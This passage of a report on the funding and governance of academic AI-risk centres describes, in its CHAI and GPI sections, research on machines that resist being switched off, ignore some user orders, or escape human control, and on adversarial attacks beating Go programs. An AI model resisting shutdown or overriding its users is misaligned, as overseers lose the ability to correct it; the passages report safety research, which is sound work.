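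CSER's assistant professors will become associate professors if they pass probation, but the title won't make their jobs permanent. Hammer joined in 2025, so her review should come in about 2028. Marcoci's should come around the same time.

### Is there any sign of financial pressure?

CSER was still hiring in 2026, but on fixed-term contracts. It advertised for a third assistant professor in Global Risk and Resilience, with applications due in February. The post was funded for three years, one year less than the first two. In July it advertised for a teaching associate, also for three years. This is not an established post, as the title of the University of Cambridge's advertisement, *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026), shows.

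Research jobs at CSER are also temporary, including the post on the government-funded Evidence Exchange and one on environmental risks that CSER advertised in an undated notice. Even some of the administration of ITH's degrees depends on short-term money. The University of Cambridge's *Postgraduate Programme Coordinator (Full Time or Part Time, Fixed Term)* advertises three years of funding for a job overseeing the CHIA degrees.

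The university hasn't yet committed to paying CSER's staff long term. It is using temporary posts to find out whether the course can pay for them, and if it can't, the university can let the contracts end without closing a permanent department. None of this proves that ITH is short of money. Fixed-term contracts are normal for Cambridge researchers, and a centre in serious trouble would be unlikely to recruit an extra assistant professor.

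The sums are small for Cambridge, which has an income of about £2 billion a year, but not for the School of Arts and Humanities. The school's institutions have a combined annual budget of just over £45 million, so ITH's spending would be roughly an eighth of that if the two figures cover the same things. If ITH lost several large grants at once, the school would struggle to replace them without taking money from older subjects such as Classics or English.

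### Which parts are secure?

ITH is the most secure part of this arrangement. It has a permanent manager, several degrees and a place in the school's structure, and it can lose a grant or even a research programme without closing. The University of Cambridge's *Humanising Our Digital Futures* still lists CSER, CFI and CHIA as University Research Centres, and there is no public sign that the university plans to merge them. The centres will probably keep their names for now, and CSER's and CFI's are well known enough to help attract students and donors.

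But the university could keep the centres' names and still let much of their research end. The six new assistant professors, only two of whom appear to be permanent, would cost about £390,000 a year at the middle of the 2024 pay scale, including employer's contributions. That is less than 7% of the £6 million ITH spends each year. The rest pays for other academics, researchers, administrators and running costs, and much of it presumably comes from grants. Fees could make a small teaching staff permanent without protecting the jobs of the larger number of people who do research.

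The degrees also favour some subjects. CFI's two permanent posts are in ethical design and social science because its courses need people to teach those subjects. CSER's MPhil covers AI alongside nuclear weapons and geopolitics, pandemics, and disasters. If the MPhil succeeds, the university will have a good reason to keep someone who can teach the AI part, but that person won't have to study how to control very capable AI systems. Marcoci, for instance, works on how AI affects social and democratic institutions.

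One other permanent post could help AI-safety research more directly. In July 2025 the Department of Engineering and CFI jointly advertised for an assistant professor. The advertisement, the University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025), lists AI safety among the areas the successful candidate could choose, along with the ethical use of machine learning, fairness, and methods for understanding how AI systems reach their results. The post would suit a technical safety researcher better than one tied to CFI's ethics degrees, but the university could equally have hired someone who works only on fairness.

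AI:FAR, the long-term safety programme now based mainly at CFI, has the least protection. If AI:FAR's grants ran out, CFI could keep running its master's degrees and employing Peters and Caviola. CSER would still need someone to teach its MPhil students about AI, but the new arrangements would not oblige Cambridge to pay for another team of AI-risk researchers.

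## What became of CHAI at Berkeley?

Stuart Russell still directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, ten years after he founded it. The centre is part of a computer science department, so the professors who supervise its research would keep their jobs if its donors left. Its other staff and many of its students have depended on gifts, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and it isn't clear from CHAI's website who pays for them now. Much of the centre's public influence comes from Russell himself.

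Russell and his staff wrote most of this history themselves, in progress reports that run from 2016 to May 2023. As one would expect from a centre that depends on donations, the reports contain little about what went wrong. In 2026 the May 2023 report was still the only one in the annual reports menu on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's website, so later years are harder to follow.

### Who pays for CHAI?

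When Russell planned the centre, he estimated that it could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy. The launch grant was only about $1.1 million a year. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy thought the outcome of the NSF competition was too uncertain to wait for, and it knew of no other donor likely to give a large sum soon.

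It was not especially confident about its own grant either, giving a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the centre |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
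| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | Expansion of research and student training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to June 2022 | Nearly $780,000 | Not given |
| Effective Altruism Funds | Up to June 2022 | Over $120,000 | Not given |

The dates of the two later Open Philanthropy grants come from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The renewal was worth about $2.4 million a year, twice as much as the launch grant but far below the $7 million Russell had once imagined.

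EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total at over $17.1 million by June 2022, about 95% of what the three funders in the table had given. That total implies the renewal was then worth about $11.4 million. Open Philanthropy updated the figure in April 2024, apparently adding roughly $600,000.

The five-year period that began in January 2021 ended around January 2026. The Leverhulme Trust's ten years of funding for Russell, who led CFI's Berkeley partner group, was due to run out at about the same time. CHAI's *About* page lists its sponsors as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a technology research centre at the University of California. But the page still lists FHI as a partner more than two years after Oxford closed it, so it can't be relied on to show who was funding CHAI in 2026.

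CHAI held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026. *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes a four-day retreat on the Californian coast for about 250 invited people. A few years earlier, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, estimated in *Center for Human-Compatible AI* that such workshops cost about $1,000 per person. At that price, the 2026 workshop would have cost about $250,000. The money could have come from a new grant, from what was left of the old one, or partly from the participants.

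Cuts in US federal research funding seem to pose little direct risk to CHAI. In 2016 Russell had about $280,000 from the military research agency DARPA for his own and his students' work. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, when the NSF paid for 51 people to draw up a research agenda for AI systems that engineers can prove safe. If CHAI lost a grant like that, it would have to cancel an event but could keep its staff.

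The indirect exposure is probably larger. Berkeley's professors compete for federal grants, and Emma Pierson, one of CHAI's newer professors, has won an NSF award for early-career academics. If such grants became scarcer, these professors would need more gift money to support the same number of students.

### Professors, students and a small staff

CHAI appears to be legally just a part of the university. Its *Privacy Policy* names the Regents of the University of California, the university's governing board, as responsible for the personal data the centre collects. CHAI's researchers work within the Berkeley AI Research Lab, a much bigger group in the same field.

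In 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators at Berkeley and its partner universities, roughly 25 doctoral students and a core staff of five, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). The professors hold ordinary academic posts and supervise the students, who do much of the research. Several of the professors also sat on the committee that admits doctoral students to the lab, which gave them a say in recruitment that FHI never had at Oxford. The committee saw more and more applicants mention CHAI by name.

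The students attended two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and could take or help teach courses on the control of AI. They also selected and supervised interns. Many stayed a long time. Adam Gleave was a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023, and Michael Dennis from 2016 to 2023. This gave them time to develop difficult ideas, but their studies lasted longer than any of CHAI's known grants from Open Philanthropy.

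Like FHI, CHAI has made some use of an employer outside the university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers, employs Russell's assistant, who works at CHAI.

CHAI's present size is hard to establish. In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* listed ten professors, six researchers, seven research fellows and three administrators, but some entries were years old. One still described the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as about to join Princeton in July 2018. Mark Nitzberg, a computer scientist who has founded and run technology companies, is executive director, and Sarah Otis is assistant director. Nitzberg also runs strategic outreach for the larger Berkeley lab.

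The number of students at CHAI may have fallen after 2020. A record six doctoral students joined in autumn 2020 to work with Russell and Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher. In the year to spring 2023, only two new graduate students arrived and four finished their doctorates, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), though one year's figures don't establish a trend. Russell still described CHAI as growing, since it had also gained three postdocs and four affiliated professors. Affiliates have jobs elsewhere, however, and may spend little time on the centre's work, so counting them may overstate its growth.

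Many of CHAI's former members now have influential jobs:

| Where they went | Former CHAI researchers |
|---|---|
| Universities | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Erdem Bıyık (University of Southern California), Karthika Mohan (Oregon State) |
| AI companies | Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Alex Turner (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
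| AI-safety organisations | Adam Gleave (founder of FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR, which tests AI systems), Daniel Filan (MATS, which trains researchers) |

CHAI was only partly responsible for these careers. Sadigh, for instance, began her doctorate four years before the centre opened and came to it from another Berkeley lab. But the first reason Open Philanthropy gave for the launch grant was that more researchers would end up working on AI safety, and CHAI did well by that measure. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

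### What is an assistance game?

CHAI's founding idea is that a machine should not assume it knows what people want. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, engineers give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. A cleaning robot whose objective is an empty desk will throw away whatever is on the desk, including the only copy of a contract.

Russell proposed three principles instead: the machine's purpose is to help people bring about the future they prefer, the machine is uncertain what they prefer, and it treats what they do as evidence of their preferences. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, another Berkeley professor, expressed these principles mathematically. CHAI now calls the result an assistance game. Its two players, a person and a machine, both do well only if the outcome suits the person, but the machine starts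 without knowing what that outcome is.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot estimates a 70% chance that the papers on a desk are rubbish and a 30% chance that the owner wants them. Throwing out rubbish gains the owner 10 points, and throwing out wanted papers loses 20. If the robot acts at once, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. If it waits for the owner to look, and the owner stops it if the papers are wanted, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The robot therefore waits, even without a separate rule about letting people stop it.

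Now suppose the owner picks up a sheet, reads it and puts it back, and that people do this 80% of the time with papers they want and 20% of the time with rubbish. The chance that the owner wants the papers rises from 30% to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. Throwing them out would now lose about 9 points on average, so the robot leaves them alone. It has learned about the owner's wishes without being told. A later CHAI paper showed that a machine can learn in this way even from the state of a room, because people's past choices helped to produce it. For example, a machine could infer from a carefully sorted pile of papers that the pile probably matters to somebody.

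The argument about waiting comes from "The Off-Switch Game", a paper the same four researchers published in 2017. The argument depends on the machine's uncertainty. If the robot is wrongly certain that the papers are rubbish, it expects 10 points whether it waits or not, and any small penalty for waiting is enough to make it act. Russell admits that a machine with bad starting assumptions could come to believe that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and then resist being switched off.

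The other condition is that the owner usually knows best. In the example, if the owner made the wrong choice more than about 46% of the time, the robot would do better to ignore them. Another CHAI paper from 2017 examined this trade-off and found that the best machine obeys some orders but not all. Russell concludes from it that companies that want efficient machines will tend to build ones that sometimes ignore their users.

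Real situations are also much more complicated than one person with one robot. Two colleagues who share the desk may want different things, or one of them may pretend to care more than they do. CHAI's researchers extended an economist's theorem about combining people's preferences to groups whose members hold different beliefs, and they worked on ways to reward honesty. When they tried assistance games with real people, they found that people behaved in more complicated ways than simple models allow, though the machines could still learn from them. In 2020 Russell wrote that the work was only in its first phase.

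### What changed with large language models?

Russell wanted ordinary AI researchers to adopt the new model, so CHAI aimed its papers at the main AI conferences and he put the idea into the 2020 edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used. But companies instead built their most capable systems by training language models on enormous amounts of text and then adjusting them with people's ratings of their answers.

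The use of those ratings partly resembles CHAI's third principle, since developers treat people's choices as evidence of what they want. But developers typically use the ratings to train a fixed scoring system and then train the model to score well on it, whereas in an assistance game the machine keeps learning what the person wants while it works. Shah and several CHAI colleagues defended assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which won a workshop prize in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

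CHAI had done some work on language models. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted 54 papers between July 2020 and December 2021. One of them, by Hendrycks and colleagues, measured language models' knowledge of many subjects, but much of the other work was about robots, learning preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Russell called ChatGPT's release in November 2022 "a turning point" because it moved the promise and dangers of powerful AI from hypothetical debate into mainstream discussion. He saw it as a chance for CHAI to pay more attention to the rules governments were beginning to write. He also argued that language models made CHAI's insistence on proof more important, because nobody designs them in the traditional sense or can explain how they work.

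CHAI's best evidence for this came from Go. Its researchers, with colleagues elsewhere, trained a program to search for weaknesses in Go systems that play far better than any person. The program beat them with a silly strategy that a human player would have seen through. The experiment is a good warning against trusting a system just because it usually performs well. It doesn't prove that language models have equally simple flaws, or that anyone can build an equally useful system on principles that are easier to verify.

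The centre's research had become more mixed by 2026. The call for posters for that year's workshop listed 15 suggested subjects. "LLM safety and guardrails" was second, while assistance games shared an entry with collaboration between people and AI. Others included interpretability (working out how a trained model reaches its results), "structured safety cases" (organised arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended). CHAI was inviting work from the whole field, so the list doesn't show how its own people divided their time.

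The research fellows on CHAI's website have similarly varied interests. Ben Plaut studies how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and wants safety methods that researchers can test on today's systems but that might still work on much more advanced ones. Khanh Nguyen has worked on AI systems that learn from comments in ordinary language and ask questions when needed, an approach similar in spirit to an assistance game. Michael Cohen has identified conditions under which an advanced system that makes long-term plans would escape human control, and has designed idealised systems that avoid those conditions.

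CHAI's description of its purpose has hardly changed. In late 2026, CHAI's *Our Research* still presented it as a lab "devoted to re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". A critic could say that companies have already chosen AI's foundations, and that a theorem about an ideal assistant doesn't help with the systems people use. Russell would reply that nobody knows how to make those systems reliably safe, so somebody should work on an alternative. That is a good reason for a university to do the work, since companies have little incentive to start over. It's less clear how a small academic group could get even a good alternative adopted.

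### Which of the policy work is CHAI's?

Russell has spent a lot of time on public debate and policy, and CHAI's reports describe his activities alongside the centre's. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual series. By his own account, he gave hundreds of talks and interviews in the year to May 2023. He attended a meeting about AI at 10 Downing Street, spoke to the staff of several US senators and signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

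He also campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, which takes up a sizeable part of his time, though little of CHAI's published technical research is about it. In 2023 he co-chaired an expert group on the future of AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and a similar council at the World Economic Forum.

Stuart Russell now also holds positions outside CHAI. In 2022 he became the first director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which covers neuroscience and gene editing as well as AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, lists him on its team page. He also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. His work for these organisations may make CHAI's ideas better known, but CHAI doesn't control them and would not keep his positions if he left.

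The centre has a small policy programme. In 2022 it hired Brian Judge, a political scientist, as a policy fellow, and its research associates have catalogued AI legislation. Its most distinctive work is on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Russell often cites them as an example of the standard model going wrong, because they pursue a fixed objective such as keeping people engaged. He blames them for pushing users toward extremes.

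Jonathan Stray, a former journalist who is now a senior scientist at CHAI, studies how to design better recommender systems. He and several other scholars submitted a brief in a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms are liable for what their software recommends. They argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, not on what kind of algorithm it used. They thought a rule based on the kind of algorithm would discourage companies from trying safer ones. According to Russell, the brief came up in the oral arguments.

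CHAI's largest claim about its influence is harder to assess. In his 2023 report, Russell called his involvement "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. He wrote this before the EU had adopted the law, so he can only have been referring to a draft, and many other people were lobbying over the same text.

### Could CHAI outlast Russell?

Open Philanthropy was fairly open about how much its support for CHAI depended on Russell. In 2016 it wrote that he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Founders Pledge later recommended CHAI to its donors with nearly the same sentence, but its view was not independent, because it relied on Open Philanthropy's research and on the judgement of Daniel Dewey, who had been one of FHI's first AI-safety researchers. CHAI got most of its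 money because a few people who knew each other well had decided that Russell was unusually valuable.

Five of the seven research fellows on the centre's website name Russell as their mentor or as the person they work with. Doctoral students depend on him less because some have other supervisors, such as Dragan or Abbeel. If he retired, the students could probably finish their degrees with another professor in the department. The postdocs and staff would have more difficulty because a new director would have to persuade donors to keep paying them.

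Russell took his first degree in 1982, so who will succeed him is becoming a practical question. CHAI lists no deputy faculty director. Dragan and Abbeel seem the obvious candidates, since both have been part of the centre since its launch and helped to invent its main idea, but each also has a separate research career in robotics. Abbeel was also working at OpenAI during CHAI's first year. Nitzberg could keep the centre running, but he isn't one of the professors who supervise its students.

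A new director might also change what CHAI studies. Two of the newer professors on its list, Pierson and Serina Chang, mainly use AI to study health, inequality and human behaviour. This research is valuable and may attract funders who have no interest in superintelligence, but if they led CHAI, it would probably be quite different from the centre Russell founded.

CHAI has a good chance of surviving in some form because Russell's colleagues in the department have secure jobs, a steady supply of applicants and a shared interest in how machines can learn what people want. But it has not yet shown that it can raise money without him. A large multi-year grant led by another professor would be better evidence of that than another successful workshop.

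## Do money and governance explain which centres survived?

Money and governance together explain much of why some centres survived and others didn't, but neither is enough alone. FHI had the largest annual funding of the four centres, but it closed because its host would no longer employ its staff, and some of its funding was left unspent. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same Oxford faculty, seems to have got on much better with its host, but it closed too, possibly because its funding ended. A centre apparently needs both a donor who will pay for its staff and a university that will employ them.

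### Three kinds of survival

A centre survives as a unit if its university still recognises it, with a name, a place in the university's structure and someone in charge. None of the four appears to have been a separate legal entity, so this recognition is the closest equivalent to legal survival. A centre survives as a staffed group if it employs researchers and can replace those who leave. Its AI-risk research programme survives if a recognisable team continues the work, at the centre or elsewhere.

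FHI's AI governance team, GovAI, left in 2021 and had 17 researchers by the end of 2025. By 2022 FHI could replace hardly anyone who left, but it kept its name for almost two more years. CSER still has its name, staff and a new master's course, but only three of its 11 researchers worked on AI in January 2025. The AI-risk group that began at the now-closed FHI is therefore larger than the one at CSER, although GovAI did most of its growing outside Oxford and CSER's AI researchers mostly moved to CFI.

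How the centres rank depends on which kind of survival is being compared. CSER, CFI and CHAI tie on survival as units. CFI ranks first for jobs that belong to the centre itself because it has two permanent posts. CHAI has the best claim to have kept its original research programme. The table includes GPI as a fifth case.

| | FHI | CSER | CFI | CHAI | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2005 | 2012 | 2016 | 2016 | 2018 |
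| Main general funding | £1.6m, then up to £13.4m over 3 years | 5-year grant, amount not given | £10m over 10 years | $5.6m, then $12m, each over 5 years | At least £7.2m in several grants |
| Funders | Several, later mainly one | Several | One main funder, others for projects | Mainly one | One known major funder |
| Fit with host's discipline | Poor by 2018 | Loose | Good | Good | Good |
| Size beside host | Larger, according to Ough | Small part of a school | Small part of a school | Small part of a department | Not given |
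| Director's post | Postdoc at first, later professor | Fixed-term | Permanent chair at first | Permanent chair | Oxford professor, then a professor on leave from Toronto |
| Teaching | None required | Master's from 2025 | Master's from about 2020 | Doctoral students | Fellowships and predoctoral training |
| Outside board | Only for its separate charity | 15 advisers | Not given | Not given | At least seven advisers |
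| Unit in 2026 | Closed April 2024 | Open | Open | Open | Closed July 2025 |
| Staff in 2026 | None | Mostly fixed-term | Some permanent | Permanent professors, others on gifts | None |
| AI-risk research in 2026 | Continues elsewhere, mainly at GovAI | A small part | One of several programmes | Main subject | Left to individual researchers |

### The more conventional institute closed too

GPI studied how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and psychology. It shared a faculty, a building and a major donor with FHI, but it kept hiring during FHI's freeze. In November 2024, Ough cited it as proof that such an institute could survive the faculty's bureaucracy. It closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*.

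GPI's staff published work that a philosophy faculty would recognise, including papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Some criticised their own field. David Thorstad, for example, wrote "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" and "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk". GPI also ran 20 academic workshops and a predoctoral programme in economics, which placed 14 alumni at universities such as Stanford, MIT and Oxford.

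The institute's list of philosophy publications has 13 entries under AI risk. Several are by Elliott Thornley, who studied how to build a useful AI agent that would not resist being switched off. CHAI's approach to this problem is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, whereas Thornley proposes giving it incomplete preferences. His agent can prefer one plan to another if both keep it running for the same length of time, but it has no preference between plans that keep it running for different lengths of time. It therefore has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown.

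The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also had a distinguished advisory board. Its *Our team* page lists Peter Singer, the economist Michael Kremer, and both the current and a former White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford. GPI still closed, which suggests that a good academic reputation is not enough to keep a centre open.

The centre has given no reason for closing. On its farewell page, it says only that a community of researchers will continue many parts of its work. A shortage of money is the best-supported explanation, though there is little evidence for it.

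Open Philanthropy had been paying for much of GPI. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* records a grant of £2.4 million over five years, and another in 2021 was worth almost the same over four. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* (2023) records two more for operational costs, together worth about £2.4 million. In late 2024, a reader of GPI's new research agenda pointed out on an online forum that no new Open Philanthropy grant had appeared for a year. The reader also had the impression that GPI had stopped hiring postdocs, and noted that it had not run its fellowship for doctoral students that year.

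Someone replied on GPI's behalf that running the fellowship less often saved money, but that this was a side benefit. They said GPI had decided to do less research in-house and instead support researchers at other universities. That could have been a sincere change of strategy, a tactful way to describe a smaller budget, or both.

GPI closed 21 months after the October 2023 grants, about when an institute might close if it had spent its last large award. But the decision to close could also have caused the gap in funding, because a donor has no reason to renew a grant to an institute that plans to shut. There is no public sign of a quarrel with the faculty, but that isn't strong evidence that there was none, since most of what is known about FHI's quarrel comes from former staff who chose to talk about it.

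GPI's closure weakens the argument that Oxford's philosophers could permanently accept an institute of this type. But in 2021 the faculty let GPI hire while it stopped FHI from hiring, which is still good evidence that the freeze was specific to FHI.

Some of GPI's work has continued elsewhere. Lucius Caviola, a former GPI staff member, now has one of CFI's two permanent posts at Cambridge. GPI also hosted lectures in memory of the philosopher Derek Parfit, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *UOI Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes the Parfit Memorial Lecture as a continuing event that encourages research on global priorities. Before it closed, GPI had carried on some of FHI's work on digital minds. Patrick Butlin of GPI and Robert Long, who had led that programme at FHI, co-wrote "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024) with others.

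### Did richer centres last longer?

FHI was the richest of the centres and the first to close, which makes it the clearest case against more money protecting a centre. At its peak it could have drawn about £4.5 million a year from Open Philanthropy, compared with £1 million a year for CFI from the Leverhulme Trust and $2.4 million a year for CHAI. The money may even have done some harm, because it paid for growth that the faculty's office couldn't or wouldn't handle.

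The length of a grant looks like a more promising explanation. Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that long-term funding with few restrictions on the subject is worth more than a large amount. CFI fits this well, since it had a ten-year grant and has lasted ten years, but a centre would be expected to last as long as its grant. CFI's grant is only now running out, and the five years of CHAI's last large award ended around January 2026, so neither centre has yet shown that it can last long without that money.

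FHI, by contrast, began with enough money for three years and lasted nearly 19. Ough reports that Toby Ord, in his eulogy at FHI's wake, said the institute had far outlived its first funding. None of the three surviving centres has lasted as long yet. CSER won't reach that age until about 2031, and CFI and CHAI won't until about 2035.

Having several funders doesn't explain which centres survived either. CSER has had many, but so did FHI before 2018, and FHI closed. According to Sandberg, members of the public also wrote to the university offering FHI small donations. CHAI has depended overwhelmingly on one donor and is still open.

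A second donor helps a centre when the first one leaves. Losing a donor may have been GPI's problem and could soon be CHAI's. FHI's problem was different, because the faculty had stopped its fundraising altogether. Open Philanthropy funded all three centres as well as GovAI, so a change of mind at that one foundation could have hurt most of the field at once.

### The team that changed hosts

The best evidence that governance mattered comes from FHI's split in 2021, when its AI governance team left and became GovAI. Until then, the team and the rest of FHI had the same director, largely the same donor and the same faculty. Afterwards, GovAI could hire whomever it could afford, while FHI still needed the faculty's permission. GovAI grew and FHI shrank. Their offices can't account for the difference, because the two groups worked in the same building for a while after the split.

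The comparison is imperfect, because the people who left may have been better organised, and demand for their subject was growing faster. But money can't be the main explanation, because both groups had access to it and only one was free to hire with it.

FHI and GPI both had a possible alternative employer nearby, the charity Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). Its *Trustees' Report* (2024) says the charity shared knowledge with both institutes, sometimes gave them grants, and still shared offices with GPI. But FHI's remaining staff had wanted to stay at Oxford.

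### Permanent posts, teaching and discipline

Permanent posts protect the people who hold them and make a research programme more likely to survive, but they do less to protect a centre. CHAI's professors would keep their jobs if the centre closed, so their department could lose CHAI without losing any professors.

GPI's founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosopher who kept her academic career when she stepped down in 2022. Her successor, Vivalt, had a permanent job in another country. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto but would still return there in the autumn to teach. Both arrangements left Oxford with little obligation to keep GPI open. CFI's two permanent posts belong to the centre, which is a stronger commitment, but CFI got them only in 2025, when it had already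 survived for nine years.

Teaching also started too late to explain much about why CSER and CFI survived. CSER existed for almost 13 years before its first master's students were due to arrive, so their fees can't be the reason it lasted. CFI started its first degree four or five years after it opened, while its main grant was still running. Degrees may well determine whether the two centres still exist in 2035. GPI's training programmes suggest that some kinds of teaching help more than others, because fellowships and predoctoral jobs cost a centre money, whereas a popular master's degree brings some in.

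Daily life seems to be easier for a centre when its host faculty matches its discipline. GPI could hire philosophers through a philosophy faculty without much trouble, while FHI struggled to hire scientists through the same faculty. But GPI has closed despite suiting its faculty, and CSER, which employs volcano experts and historians in a school of arts and humanities, is still open. A good fit removes one common source of conflict, but it doesn't fund salaries.

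### Does the person in charge make the difference?

FHI's relations with the university improved when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh began to meet the faculty's administrator every month, which gives some support to the idea that a centre needs a leader who looks after that relationship. This is better evidence than a comparison between centres, because it compares the same institute before and after the meetings began.

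The other centres provide limited evidence. CSER has had three directors since the start of 2023, which must have made it harder to build lasting relationships within the university, but it is still open. GPI closed even though it seems to have had good relations with its host university. So a careful leader can prevent one kind of failure, but an otherwise secure centre can survive a change of leader every year or two.

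The evidence is also biased. Journalists asked FHI's staff about emails, SIM cards and risk assessments because they wanted to know why the institute had closed. Nobody has investigated whether Stuart Russell's staff at Berkeley follow similar administrative rules, and some of the surviving centres may frustrate their administrators just as much.

Boards of advisers can speak up for a centre but can't approve its contracts, and they have probably had little effect on which centres survived. GPI had an excellent board and still closed. CSER's executive director said its board of professors limited what he could do, but the board also gave the centre senior allies inside Cambridge. Cambridge's separate institute for its centres probably matters more, because it keeps them from depending on a single faculty, but it dates only from November 2023 and so can't explain how they survived the first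 decade.

### Was it simply Oxford?

Both closed institutes belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and both surviving British ones belong to Cambridge. The host university alone could therefore explain which centres survived, without any of the other factors in the table. This can't be ruled out with so few universities involved, but two other centres at Oxford make it less likely.

According to Sandberg, FHI spent a long time "inside and alongside" the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two shared an office building in FHI's first years. The Uehiro Centre opened two years before FHI and was still active in 2026 as the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Its staff had recently appeared on podcasts about pandemic ethics and female circumcision. Philosophers at Oxford can evidently run a long-lived centre on controversial questions if the questions are recognisably ethics.

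The other is the Institute for Ethics in AI, also linked to the philosophy faculty. It began with a £150 million gift that the American financier Stephen Schwarzman made in 2019 to Oxford as a whole, not to a particular researcher. The money was mostly for a new humanities building, but the plans included the institute, and the building opened in 2025 with a place for it. Having accepted such a gift and put up the building, Oxford can't easily let the institute disappear when a few contracts expire, and no donor to FHI ever had that kind of hold over the university.

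But the Institute for Ethics in AI is a poor substitute for FHI. In *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, a discussion held after FHI closed, one participant saw some overlap between the two institutes but couldn't think of any idea from the ethics institute that had influenced them. In the same discussion, GPI was suggested as the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. These are the opinions of FHI's admirers, and the ethics institute wasn't trying to please them. The institute's position suggests that a large gift to the university can secure a centre for AI ethics. Nobody has tried this with a centre for existential risk, so it is hard to say whether Oxford would have accepted.

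The two institutes that closed, FHI and GPI, also had close ties to effective altruism, and GPI's closure makes those ties a slightly more plausible explanation. The dates still don't fit it well. FHI's freeze came before the FTX scandal, and almost a year after the scandal Open Philanthropy was still recommending money for GPI that would go partly through Oxford. If the university wanted to cut its links with the movement because of the scandal, it did not act quickly. A shared donor could explain the pattern just as well, since an institute with close ties to one movement usually has few other sources of money.

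### What five cases can't show

Five cases are far too few to test six explanations. Tossing a coin for each centre would correctly predict whether all five closed once in 32 attempts. With six predictors no better than a coin, the chance that at least one fits every case is about 17%. So it proves little that the host university fits all five, with both Oxford institutes closed and the three centres elsewhere open. Teaching also fits if one counts degrees but not fellowships. Other predictors are just as flexible, and whoever applies them already knows which centres closed. CSER's fit with its host, for instance, could count as good or bad depending on whether one considers its historians or its volcano experts.

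It is also unclear whether two closures out of five is a lot, because that depends on how often universities close centres funded by gifts and grants. If 30% of them close within 20 years, the chance of at least two closures among five centres is about 47%, and the closures of FHI and GPI would need no special explanation. If only 10% close, the chance is about 8%, and something unusual probably happened at Oxford. The 30% and 10% rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the centres are independent, which these were not. Blaming a particular faculty or director would require knowing the real rate.

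The comparison is also skewed because it covers only famous centres. People remember them because they had a bestselling author, a well-known textbook writer or Stephen Hawking at the opening. Nobody writes a history or a magazine article about a centre with three postdocs that quietly ended with its first grant, so the list leaves out the most ordinary way to fail. It may also leave out dull centres that have survived for decades on modest budgets. A fairer test would take every centre that a few universities opened on temporary money in the same years, and record how each was run before anyone knew which would close.

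## What does a university give an AI-risk centre, and what does it cost?

A university gives an AI-risk centre a respectable name, doctoral students and, for a few people, permanent jobs. In return it controls whom the centre hires, how quickly and at what salary. FHI had little choice but to accept these terms in 2005, when few other employers wanted people to study human extinction. By 2026 most staff at AI-safety organisations worked outside universities, so a new group had other options.

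### Did FHI have to be difficult?

In the days after FHI closed, people on an online forum for effective altruists asked why Oxford had failed to get along with such a well-known institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the biggest cause was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" at managing the relationship. He had copied the phrase from an earlier comment, and later admitted it was blunter than his usual style.

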